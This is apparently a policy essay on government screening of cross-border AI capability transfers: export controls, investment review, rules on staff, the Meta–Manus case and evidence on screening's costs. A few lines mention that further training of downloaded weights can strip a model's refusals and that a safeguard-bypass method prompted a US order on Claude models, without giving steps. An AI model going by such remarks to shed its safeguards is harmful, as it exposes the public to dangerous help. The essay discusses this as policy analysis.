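# Government screening of AI capability transfers across borders: whether to do it, and how to write review rules companies can plan around

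## What crosses a border when AI capability moves, and which laws review it

Several governments now review deals and other acts that move artificial intelligence (AI) technology abroad, mostly under laws they wrote for weapons, industrial goods and foreign takeovers. The sale of Manus is one example. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports on its own, in March 2025 and recast it as a Singapore company that summer, according to ChinaTechNews's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it in December. China ordered the parties to reverse the sale in April 2026, and in August China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported that the company would operate independently again.

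An AI capability transfer is any act that enables people or firms in another country to build, run or control an AI system that they could not before. Screening is a government's case-by-case review of such transfers, with the power to record them, attach conditions, block them or reverse them. Capability can cross a border through a file, an engineer or a purchase of shares. These differ considerably in what the recipient can do immediately and in whether anyone can reverse the transfer.

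### The channels

The most compact thing that can cross a border is a file of model weights, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "the numerical parameters that encode an AI model's intelligence". Training, which sets those numbers, is the expensive part. Regulators measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The total number used in training is the model's training compute, a rough stand-in for how capable the model is. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, while 100,000 such chips at full speed would need under twelve days. Yet a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

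Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is often enough to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, lets the holder resume training from that point and take it in a different direction. The transfer can't be reversed in practice, because nobody can prove that a recipient has deleted every copy. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, makes the transfer to the whole world at once. The weights do not supply the method for making a better successor.

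The method for building a model lies in source code and training know-how, which include the programs that run the training, the recipes for choosing and cleaning data, and the record of which experiments failed. A recipient with chips and data can use these to build and keep improving its own models, so the gain comes later than with weights and probably lasts longer. A court can forbid a company to use stolen code, but it cannot make engineers forget a technique. Much know-how is also never written down and passes instead through training courses or video calls.

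Much AI capability also consists of what people know, so it can cross a border when they do. An engineer who has rescued a large training run knows things that aren't recorded in any repository. How much a new employer gains depends on whether it has the computing power to use that knowledge, and on whether one person or a whole team moves. Capability also moves when a foreign researcher learns a technique in a laboratory and takes it home. A government can stop someone from leaving, though this clearly restricts that person's freedom. Calling someone back recovers little once they have taught their new colleagues.

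The sale of a company transfers all of these together: the weights, the code, the users and (if they stay) the staff, along with the legal right to decide what happens to them. When founders instead move a company's headquarters abroad, the same people may go on running the same product, in which case no foreigner can do anything new at first. But the move changes which government has authority over the company, and it makes any later sale harder for the home state to control.

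Ownership is the part of a sale that a government can reverse. It can issue an unwinding order, which requires the parties to undo a completed transaction, for example by returning shares to the sellers. The law firm O'Melveny (2026) compared unwinding Meta's purchase of Manus to having to "unscramble the eggs", because Meta had already integrated the business. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* reported that the parties had to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their state before the purchase, and that it was unclear what those assets were. Even if the parties restored the assets perfectly, Meta's engineers would keep whatever they had learned in the meantime.

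Hosted access transfers the least capability. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user sends requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program call another. The user gets answers but cannot copy or inspect the model, and the provider can cut off access at any time. However, a customer can collect large numbers of answers and train a rival model to imitate them, a technique called distillation, and the customer keeps that model even after losing access. Renting computing power over the internet differs from hosted access because the tenant may bring its own code and leave with a model it has trained.

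### Four families of law

No government has a single law covering all cross-border transfers of AI capability. Four families of law may apply, each triggered by a different event: an item leaves the country, a foreigner buys into a domestic company, a domestic investor puts money abroad, or a person gains access to the capability. Within each family, the company's duty may be light, such as a notification, which tells the government about a transfer without needing its consent, or heavy, such as a licence, which the company must have before the transfer takes place.

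**Export controls** depend on what is being transferred. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry publish a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and need only register the contract for any others, according to a MOFCOM spokesperson's statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists patent assignments and licences, technical secrets and technical services as exports, along with any other transfer through trade, investment or cooperation. It puts the fine for exporting restricted technology without approval at one to five times the illegal income. A draft of October 2026 would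 add controls on 23 AI technologies.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on whether the item is on a control list and where it is going, though the buyer's identity or intended use can also trigger a requirement. The list no longer includes model weights. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the congressional audit agency. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and open-weight models were exempt, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry for weights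 in November 2026.

The remaining controls on model weights are mostly discretionary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The statute ties the power to send these letters to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has used it fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Companies have no published rule they can use to predict when they will receive one.

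In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit issues export licences. The European Union (EU) has a common control list under its Dual-Use Regulation, but national authorities decide licence applications. In both systems, emailing a listed technology abroad is an export, just as shipping it is, and a suspected military or weapons use can mean that unlisted items also require a licence.

**Inbound investment review** screens foreign purchases of domestic companies, or of stakes in them. China's review office sits in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, which leads the reviews jointly with MOFCOM. Under MOFCOM's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020), the review measures, the parties must file before investing in defence-related fields, or before a foreign investor takes actual control of a business in a field such as key technologies or important information technology.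 The measures cover both direct and indirect investments. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) dates the office's first publicly disclosed prohibition to April 2026, more than five years after the system began, so companies have very little precedent to show how the office interprets these terms.

The American counterpart is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury. Most filings are voluntary, though the committee can open a review itself, and only the President can prohibit a deal. Filing is mandatory for some investments in companies with "critical technologies", a category defined largely by the export control list. So when BIS removes an entry from that list, fewer deals require a CFIUS filing.

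In Britain, the Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit administers the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Buyers must notify the government of acquisitions that take their shareholding above set thresholds in sensitive sectors, including AI, and ministers can call in other deals for review. The Act also covers control over assets such as software and trade secrets, so ministers can review a licence of source code even when no company changes hands. In the EU, member states screen deals and make the decisions, but the European Commission may give an opinion.

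**Outbound investment rules** apply to domestic investors who put money abroad. The US Treasury's programme, in force since January 2025, requires Americans to notify it of certain investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and forbids others. A US laboratory's move to Singapore would not trigger it. China's regulation, in force since 1 July 2026 and translated in full in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, covers technology transfers as well as investment. Under Article 15, the NDRC, MOFCOM and other agencies review outbound investments, and disposals of related assets, that "affect or may affect national security". Article 13 forbids investors to pass restricted technology abroad without authorisation, including through the posting of technical staff, overseas training and cross-border technical guidance. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the scope, procedure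 and thresholds of the security review still await implementing rules.

Britain has no separate regime for screening outbound investment and relies on its National Security and Investment Act 2021 and its export controls. In January 2025, the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that member states review their investors' deals abroad in AI, chips and quantum technology.

**Rules on people** are the least extensive of the four. Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The employer must apply to BIS for a licence whenever an actual export there would need one. The rule normally covers only what is on the control list, though a letter can extend it quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that an order of June 2026 on two of Anthropic's Claude models extended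 to the company's own non-citizen employees. In Britain, the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets many foreign nationals before they study or do research in sensitive subjects. The EU has no general deemed export rule, and its members control their own work and study visas. China relies on Article 13, which addresses what investors do with their staff.

### Gaps and double coverage

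Set against the channels, the four families leave some cells nearly empty and crowd others.

| Channel | Export controls | Inbound review | Outbound rules | Rules on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | China: licence if restricted. US: no list entry, private letters only | With a company; in the UK also as an asset | China: if an investor transfers them | US: only if controlled |
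| Source code and know-how | Yes, if listed | With a company; in the UK also as an asset | China: yes, including training and remote guidance | US: deemed export, if controlled |
| People | Only the technical help they give | No | China: staff whom an investor sends abroad | Mostly foreigners coming in; few rules for citizens leaving |
| Sale of a company | Listed technology that goes with it | Yes | China: disposals tied to outbound investments | No |
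| Relocation of a company | Listed technology that goes with it | Usually no, for want of a foreign buyer | China: probably. US: no | Only for staff who move |
| Hosted access | Mostly no | No | No | Only by special order |

The hosted-access row reflects a long-standing American reading of "export". BIS has held that a company exports software when it sends code abroad or offers it for download there, but not when foreigners merely use the software on a US server, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The November 2026 rule narrows this position by regulating hardware. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule's main provision covers rented computing power, not a Chinese customer's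 queries to an American model. The Chinese draft of October 2026 similarly covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

It is harder to say which law covers an engineer who resigns and takes a job abroad. No item has shipped, no company has changed hands, and someone who makes no investment is probably not an "investor" under Article 13. A rival that hires twenty such engineers one at a time may gain most of what it would have gained by buying their employer, without triggering an inbound review.

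A seller, by contrast, may have to satisfy at least three sets of rules at once. According to CGTN (2026), Chinese officials said in January 2026 that they would check the Manus deal against the rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data leaving the country, but the order that followed was based only on the foreign investment review. Clearance under one set of rules does not protect a seller under the others, because Article 14 of the outbound regulation leaves the regimes for export control, data and foreign exchange in force alongside it.

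To close the gaps, a legislator has to widen the review perimeter, the set of transfers that a rule subjects to screening, as defined by the technology, the act, the parties and the link to the country. If the perimeter is narrow, covering for example only company sales or shipments of model weights trained with more than a set amount of compute, a company can easily check whether it applies before signing anything. But a narrow perimeter misses training courses and the hiring of people one after another, and people who want to avoid review will learn to use those routes. A rule that covers those routes must also cover things technical teams do every week, such as recruiting a foreign colleague or debugging a partner's code over a call. The state could then take an interest in any competent team, even one that has built nothing dangerous, which gives founders a reason to incorporate in another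 country before they have anything worth reviewing.

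## Deciding whether to screen at all

A government that screens AI transfers will delay some harmless deals and deter others, but it may stop a few harmful ones. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how many transfers are harmful, how well officials can spot them, and how companies respond to being screened. Research on foreign investment provides decent evidence about how companies respond, but there is very little evidence on the first two questions.

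### The case for screening

Defenders of screening usually start with transfers that a government can't undo, such as a handover of model weights or training methods. A two-month wait for approval hurts a company, but it can still sell afterwards. That difference is a good reason to check before a transfer instead of after it, if the technology is dangerous or valuable enough to be worth the trouble. Checking every transfer is harder to justify, because most irreversible transfers are harmless and a long review can put a start-up out of business permanently.

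Foreign buyers can also take taxpayer-funded research abroad. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes the case of Kateeva, which MIT-trained scientists founded in 2008 to make inkjet printers for display screens. The US Department of Energy supported the company, but American venture capitalists lost interest because manufacturing required so much money. In 2016, Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers, led an $88 million funding round. Over the next few years they tightened their control, the founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

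A reviewer could have blocked the 2016 round, but Kateeva might then have failed, and taxpayers would still have had nothing to show for their money. Where public funding is the main worry, a funding agency could put conditions on foreign ownership into its grants, which would affect only the companies that took the money.

Chinese officials and commentators made a broader version of this argument after the state ordered Meta to give up Manus. Zhu Youping, a researcher at a centre under China's planning agency, told the press that regulators look at where the technology, data and talent came from, wherever the company is registered. Asia Times reported that, on this view, Manus had used domestic resources to create value and then cashed it in offshore. One columnist called the sale a form of "technology smuggling". This is a claim to a share in whatever a country's engineers build, which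 goes well beyond security. It also has no obvious limit, because every founder was trained in some country that could make the same claim.

Military and cyber uses of AI are a firmer basis for screening, one that even some opponents of controls accept. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that controls cannot stop AI from spreading. But they concede that a model with strong offensive cyber skills could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if the model's safeguards failed. However, almost any AI transfer has a military use in principle. As Paine and colleagues point out, the same algorithms run consumer apps and weapons, and computer vision built for shops might later guide a missile. Reviewers therefore have to judge how much difference a particular transfer would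 make.

A government also cannot respond to a transfer it doesn't know about. According to Zhu, neither Meta nor Manus declared their deal to Chinese regulators, who intervened in January 2026, after Meta had announced it publicly. Economic self-interest leads companies to protect their technology from competitors, but it also leads them to sell it when the price is right. The venture capital firm a16z (2018) called self-interest the best deterrent against leaks while American legislators were debating stricter review, arguing that companies already have every reason to guard their own technology. But the seller receives the money while the whole country bears any harm to national security, and Paine and colleagues note that start-ups often leave that harm out of their decisions. The US counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2024), also warns that foreign actors can obtain a start-up's proprietary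 data during the investment process itself, possibly before any deal closes.

I find no good reply to the argument from ignorance, but it justifies less than its defenders often want, because a government can learn about a deal without having the power to stop it.

There is some evidence that investors carry knowledge home. Paine and colleagues describe work by the economist Ufuk Akcigit and others on foreign companies that bought stakes in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, most in fields where that country had lagged. The increase associated with Chinese investments was two to three times the average. The researchers' VoxEU summary, *Cross-border venture capital, technology flows, and national security*, warns that these are correlations. A company that already plans to enter a field might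 both buy into a start-up and file more patents.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018 provides a better test. It extended American investment review from takeovers to minority stakes that bring board seats or access to private technical information. Before the law, American biotech start-ups tended to advance in step with Chinese start-ups that had the same Chinese investors and worked on similar therapies. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind, according to a 2025 working paper by Fiona Paine. One would expect this pattern if screening had slowed the flow of know-how, at least in drug development.

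### The case against

William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who oversaw American export controls, describes the choice as a dilemma in his 2026 CSIS column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. If the government controls too little, adversaries gain military capabilities, but if it controls too much, domestic companies lose the sales that pay for their next products, and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers. He thinks hawks in Washington discount the harm of keeping American technology at home because they assume it will always be the best, while doves, who want to sell it everywhere, ignore how much would reach China and Russia through careless or criminal sales. Reinsch sees no clear right answer and falls back on the advice to "run faster".

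Some evidence supports the point about lost revenue. Paine and colleagues cite research on American suppliers that stopped selling to Chinese buyers under the chip controls. The suppliers struggled to find new customers, and their profits, employment and market value fell.

Running faster is sensible, but it doesn't help an official decide a particular case. The dilemma is also sharpest for things that companies sell repeatedly, such as chips or access to a model, because each refusal costs revenue year after year. A laboratory that sells itself and its training methods is paid once, and the buyer gains the means to compete with the seller's country from then on. Reinsch's argument therefore counts more heavily against restricting customers' access than against reviewing the sale of know-how.

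Graylin and Rosenwasser base their claim that controls cannot stop the spread largely on the chip controls. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the controls sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build a cheaper, self-sufficient alternative, which they then gave away. Paine and colleagues cite a study of an earlier case that fits this suspicion. In 2007, the United States restricted sales to China of products with military uses. Chinese imports of those products fell and stayed down, but the affected companies became more likely to invest in research and to hold patents.

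These facts don't prove that the chip controls failed, because nobody knows how fast the gap would have closed if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted. The OpenRouter figures reflect what customers choose, and a cheap model can win customers without being the most capable. Still, it seems right that screening can only delay the spread of capability. The delay is very valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix software before attackers get a model that can find the flaws, but it has no value when a rival has already published an equivalent. The claim that capability spreads anyway is therefore close to decisive against screening a method in a published paper or an open-weight model, but fairly weak against screening the unreleased weights of a leading model.

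Reviewers also make mistakes. A method of bypassing safeguards led to the June 2026 order on two Claude models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the same method worked on a competitor's public model, against which officials took no action. Most errors are more routine. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) mentions Playbrush, a Viennese start-up that makes electronic toothbrushes for children, which went through investment screening when a Japanese company bought it in 2021. The paper attributes such cases partly to officials' caution. An official who clears a dangerous deal may face a scandal, while one who delays a harmless one probably won't. Industries can add to the problem by lobbying for a place on the sensitive list to keep foreign competitors out, and secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to detect. Clear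 criteria and technical staff would prevent some of these errors but would not change officials' incentives.

Founders may react to screening before any official has heard of them, by incorporating abroad or never starting a company. When Manus moved to Singapore, it took about 40 core members of its mainland team of more than 120 and cut the rest. Asia Times attributes such moves to American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, which led founders to relocate to raise money. So one country's screening can drive companies out of another. It is unclear how often this happens, because Paine and colleagues list as an open question whether entrepreneurs relocate to escape restrictions, and nobody can count the companies that were never started. Eichenauer and colleagues cite evidence that companies within the United States move towards states with more venture capital, which suggests that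 a country that deters investors may also lose founders.

Other governments may retaliate against screening or copy it. Retaliation is hard to prove because states rarely admit to it, but imitation is common. Paine and colleagues count 37 countries that have adopted investment screening since 1995, many of them following the American model. In defending the Manus decision, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television complained that other countries were widening their security reviews. Customers can also turn to suppliers in other countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls. But a government that refrained from screening would still face other countries' reviews, so the prospect of imitation is mainly a reason to write rules that a government would be content to see others copy.

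### What investment screening did to deals and funding

Researchers can count investments before and after a screening law, which makes the costs easier to measure than the benefits. Paine's 2025 working paper compared American industries that FIRRMA covered with those it didn't. After the law, Chinese venture capital firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the covered industries, relative to the others. The total number of start-ups that received venture funding in the covered industries fell by 10%.

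This second figure is too large to be explained by the loss of Chinese investors alone. They had taken part in only about a tenth of funding rounds, so if every start-up that lost one had received no money at all, the total would have fallen by roughly 4%. American firms that used to invest alongside Chinese ones also cut their investments in American start-ups by about 29%, compared with their investments elsewhere. Paine's explanation is that the Chinese partners had brought more than money. For example, American biotech start-ups with Chinese investors were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China. Start-ups that had previously taken Chinese money also found it harder to raise their next round, and some biotech companies suspended drug projects or licensed them to others.

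The 10% is the difference between covered and uncovered industries. If some investors moved their money from covered industries to uncovered ones, the loss to the country as a whole was smaller.

Eichenauer and Wang (2024), in *Mild Deglobalization*, studied cross-border mergers and acquisitions, including small stakes, in 43 European and other mostly wealthy countries from 2007 to 2022. Governments began screening different sectors in different years, so they could compare the change in deals in a newly screened sector with the changes in other sectors in the same country and in the same sector in countries that didn't screen it. This "triple difference" method removes the effect of a national recession or a worldwide boom in one industry. Screening reduced the number of deals by 11.7% to 16.0%, or 20 to 27 deals per country. The effect was immediate and faded after two years, but deals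 didn't later rise to make up for the drop, so some of the missing deals probably never happened.

The fall was in purchases of minority stakes. Purchases of half a company or more increased, perhaps because legal costs matter less in a large deal. A French government assessment in 2018 put outside lawyers' fees at around 3.5% to 4% of a deal's value. Deals among European countries that mostly exempt one another from screening didn't fall, which makes it more likely that screening caused the drop elsewhere. The wider literature is more mixed, and Eichenauer and Wang cite one study of 17 countries between 2012 and 2018 that found screening had no effect on foreign investment flows.

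Venture capital seems more sensitive to screening. Eichenauer and colleagues applied a similar method to cross-border venture deals in Europe, using a database of 21,846 companies and excluding the pandemic years from their main estimates. Deals in screened sectors fell by about 21%. Late-stage deals, in which a company raises the large sums it needs to grow, fell by about 37%, while early-stage deals showed no clear change. The researchers estimate that Europe lost about 2,000 deals, while about 7,200 went ahead in the screened sectors.

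Governments wanted some of this. Deals that included an investor from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, fell by more than half. But purely financial investors, who can easily invest elsewhere, also made fewer deals, while deals with strategic investors, such as companies that want a particular technology, changed little. There were too few strategic deals for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern is real, screening deterred many of the investors who worried governments least.

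None of these studies can distinguish the hostile buyers whom screening rightly deterred from the harmless ones who gave up. In 2020, companies filed almost 1,800 investments with the EU member states that reported figures, and officials formally screened 21% of them. They prohibited seven and attached conditions to 45, and the parties withdrew another 26. Screening therefore visibly stopped or altered at most 78 deals, about 4% of those filed. Eichenauer and Wang infer that uncertainty and legal costs explain much of the fall in deals. This is plausible, but there would also be few bans if screening had deterred the most worrying buyers from applying.

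### American satellite makers after 1999

Critics of export controls often cite the American satellite industry. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite failed, and insurers demanded an explanation before they would cover further launches. Engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped investigate this failure and an earlier one. The US government later fined both companies over information they had shared, which officials feared could improve Chinese missiles. Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the companies' export licences covered the satellites but not data about the rockets.

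Congress responded by tightening control of the satellites themselves. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that in March 1999 Congress reclassified commercial satellites and their components as munitions, and that companies had to obtain thousands of separate licences. The reclassification put satellites and their components under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for weapons exports.

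The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. A government study attributed the fall partly to the new controls and estimated that they had cost $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). The industry's trade association claimed a much larger loss of $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, in a report covered by SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. Reinsch called the market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

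Two years later, the American share reached 69%, although satellites were still regulated as munitions. Hoffner cites this recovery to argue that critics blamed the controls too much. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession had bankrupted major satellite operators just as the rules changed. The timing also weakens the critics' case. The statistics record revenue in the year of launch, usually three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites launched in 2002 must have been ordered before the new rules could have affected buyers. The first ITAR-free satellite didn't enter the figures until 2005. Investigators later found that the best-selling ITAR-free model actually contained American parts, which suppliers had exported without the necessary licences.

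Hoffner is persuasive about the timing, and the fall in market share is weak evidence by itself. But the recovery doesn't show that the controls did little harm, since the American share might have been higher still without them. Whether the share fully recovered also depends on the measure. The Space Review put the share before 1999 at 83%, which would make 69% only a partial recovery, though the two figures may not be comparable. It also reported that Chinese operators had stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules.

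The government's later survey, which 3,780 organisations completed, is more direct evidence of how companies behaved. About a quarter of those that answered the question said they had avoided exporting space products under the munitions rules. Only 1.9%, or 23 organisations, said they had moved production or research abroad because of export controls. Companies have a motive to exaggerate the burden of regulation to a regulator, but they had the same motive on both questions. Most companies that reacted to the rules seem to have given up business rather than moved. An AI start-up might choose differently, because its engineers can relocate much more easily than a satellite factory can.

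In 2014, the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the lighter Commerce Department rules but kept the ban on sales to China, the country that had prompted the controls. Companies could then sell to allies more easily.

### Why rare cases are hard to screen

Even accurate reviewers will mostly stop the wrong deals if sensitive ones are rare. Suppose a country has 2,000 AI transfers a year, of which 20 are sensitive, and its reviewers flag 90% of the sensitive transfers and 10% of the rest. They will correctly flag 18 transfers and wrongly flag 198, so only one in twelve flagged transfers will be sensitive.

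Now suppose the government narrows its review to 200 transfers, which include 16 of the 20 sensitive ones, and the reviewers are no better than before.

| Invented figures | Wide perimeter | Narrow perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers reviewed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Sensitive transfers among them | 20 | 16 |
| Sensitive transfers flagged | 18 | about 14 |
| Harmless transfers flagged | 198 | about 18 |
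| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 44% |
| Sensitive transfers missed, inside or outside the perimeter | 2 | about 6 |

The narrower rule spares 1,800 companies a review and removes about 180 wrong flags, but the country misses roughly four more sensitive transfers a year. The narrower rule is therefore better unless missing one sensitive transfer does more harm than wrongly stopping about 50 harmless ones and reviewing another 500. Missing a transfer by a routine software company almost certainly doesn't do that much harm, but missing a transfer of the weights of a model that can break into power grids might.

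The government could get the same result by improving the reviewers instead, but it would have to cut their rate of wrong flags from 10% to below 1%, which would be hard for officials who judge intentions and future uses. Some companies, however, will arrange their deals to fall outside the narrow rule. If half of the 16 sensitive transfers avoided review this way, the reviewers would catch about seven of the original 20.

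### When screening is worth its cost

Akcigit and colleagues used a model to weigh the money foreign corporate investors bring to start-ups against the knowledge they take home. If the security cost of lost knowledge equals 2.3% of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence, the country can gain by raising barriers to these investors. If the cost is more modest, it does better to lower them. Nobody can observe this cost, and a good estimate is a long way off, but a government can still identify the transfers for which screening is most likely to be worthwhile.

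Screening is most likely to work when the recipient could not soon get something equivalent elsewhere. In the same model, restrictions help most when the foreign country is moderately far behind, close enough to catch up with help but not yet a peer. Where Chinese companies already match American ones, blocking a sale to them achieves little. A country's overall lead or lag can hide large differences between technologies, so officials need to assess the particular technique or AI model.

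The case for screening also depends on whether the government could act later. There is less need to decide in advance about hosted access, which a provider can end, than about weights or training methods, which cannot be recovered once shared. Distillation is an exception, because a customer that has used a hosted model's outputs to train its own model keeps that model after access ends. Even for weights and training methods, blocking one route is useful only if the others are reasonably hard to use. If the buyer can hire the team instead, screening burdens companies and achieves very little.

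Finally, companies need to be able to survive the review. A start-up between funding rounds may be unable to wait three months for an answer, though a large laboratory can, and the evidence from FIRRMA suggests that other investors won't necessarily replace lost foreign money. Governments sometimes propose subsidies to replace it, but Paine and colleagues cite the economist Josh Lerner's review of such programmes, which found dozens or even hundreds of failures for each success.

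The sale of a laboratory that holds unreleased weights or unpublished training methods for a leading model would meet most of these conditions, while the sale of a small company that builds products on models anyone can rent or download would meet few. Many deals fall in between, and Europe's experience is a reason for caution with those, because far more deals disappeared there than governments prohibited. A government that can't tell companies in advance which of these deals it wants to review should probably not screen them.

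## Choosing between notification, licence and prohibition

A government that only wants to know about AI transfers needs a duty to file, a penalty for not filing, and staff to read the filings. If it also wants to stop transfers, it needs grounds for refusal and a way to enforce the refusal. Meta and Manus told Chinese officials nothing about their deal. A filing duty could have dealt with that, but would not by itself have let anyone block the sale. By contrast, the American "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement even if the company has filed nothing.

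### The scale from statistics to bans

Legislators have five main instruments, and they can apply different ones to different technologies.

| Instrument | What the government learns | What the company waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reporting | Totals by country and industry, often a year late | Nothing |
| Notification after the fact | Who bought or received what, within weeks of completion | Nothing |
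| Registration before the transfer | The same facts, while officials can still act on them | At most, confirmation of the filing |
| Licence | Whatever officials ask for, including the intended use | A decision |
| Ban | Very little, since nobody files a forbidden deal | Nothing, unless it seeks an exemption |

American companies already answer regular surveys about their foreign affiliates for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government's economic statistics office. The law forbids officials to use an individual company's answers for regulation or investigation, which probably makes companies more candid but limits how the government can use the surveys. The survey totals also don't separate laboratories that train models from offices that sell subscriptions.

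Notification after the fact tells the government about the deal and puts little burden on the company. But it comes too late to stop anything irreversible, such as a handover of weights, and it achieves nothing if nobody reads the filings. In the earlier example of a country with 2,000 AI transfers a year, if an analyst spends two days on each filing, the government needs about 18 full-time analysts before it investigates anything. If it hires three, most filings will go unread.

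Registration before the transfer gives officials time to use another power, such as an investment review. But it can gradually become a licence in practice. Customers and banks may start asking for proof of registration, and officials may delay a deal by calling a filing incomplete. The company then has to wait for permission without the deadlines or grounds for refusal that a licensing law would normally contain.

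Licensing gives officials the most information and lets them attach conditions, but every applicant must wait, including the harmless majority. China's existing export controls on goods and materials give some idea of the strain. WTO Center's *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*, a reprinted news report, counts 43 public enquiries about export-control compliance on the commerce ministry's website from 2019 through 2024, and 135 in 2025 alone. About 16% of the 2025 enquiries, or only some 22, were complaints about matters such as shipment delays, though most exporters probably use private channels.

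A ban needs no review queue and few staff. But companies can move out of its reach, as Manus did by leaving for Singapore, and other governments may then respond. 荣 (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, that the Manus case played an important part in pushing China to formalise its own AI export controls. This is one journalist's reading, and China had other reasons to act, but if it is even partly right, an American restriction on investors helped lead China to restrict sellers.

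### The American outbound investment rule

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, requires notification of some transactions and bans others. Suppose a venture fund in California wants to buy 10% of a Beijing start-up whose AI controls warehouse robots. The fund is a US person, so the rule applies to it. Buying shares in a private company is a covered transaction, and so is forming a joint venture or a new Chinese subsidiary, but buying shares on a stock exchange generally isn't. Because the start-up is Chinese, the fund has to find out what kind of AI the start-up develops.

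The fund may not invest if the start-up intends its AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or has trained a model using more than a set amount of compute. For some other AI, including systems for controlling robots and models above a lower compute threshold, the fund may invest but must notify Treasury. This purchase falls into that second group, so the fund can complete it and must notify Treasury within 30 days afterwards. Treasury may ask questions, but the fund doesn't need its consent. If the same start-up had been building targeting software for the army, Treasury could have forced the fund to sell its stake and sought a fine of up to twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever was larger.

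All of this depends on what the fund knows. Under the rule, knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and "reason to know" facts that a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have uncovered. Treasury considers whether the investor questioned the company, sought contractual assurances, checked public sources and followed up warning signs. A fund that did all this and found nothing has not broken the rule. If it later learns the relevant facts, it has 30 days from then to file.

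The standard is fair to honest investors, but it limits what Treasury can discover. Treasury gets its information from an American investor, who got most of it from a Chinese company that may not want to disclose its military customers.

The US Treasury's proposed replacement for the current rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports that Treasury received approximately 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. That is about five a month across chips and AI, so officials could have read every one. The number doesn't show how many investors should have filed. Treasury also reports monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or that nobody notified, which suggests it doesn't rely on the filings alone. Some investors may have dropped notifiable deals to avoid attention, in which case a supposedly light notification requirement deterred lawful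 business.

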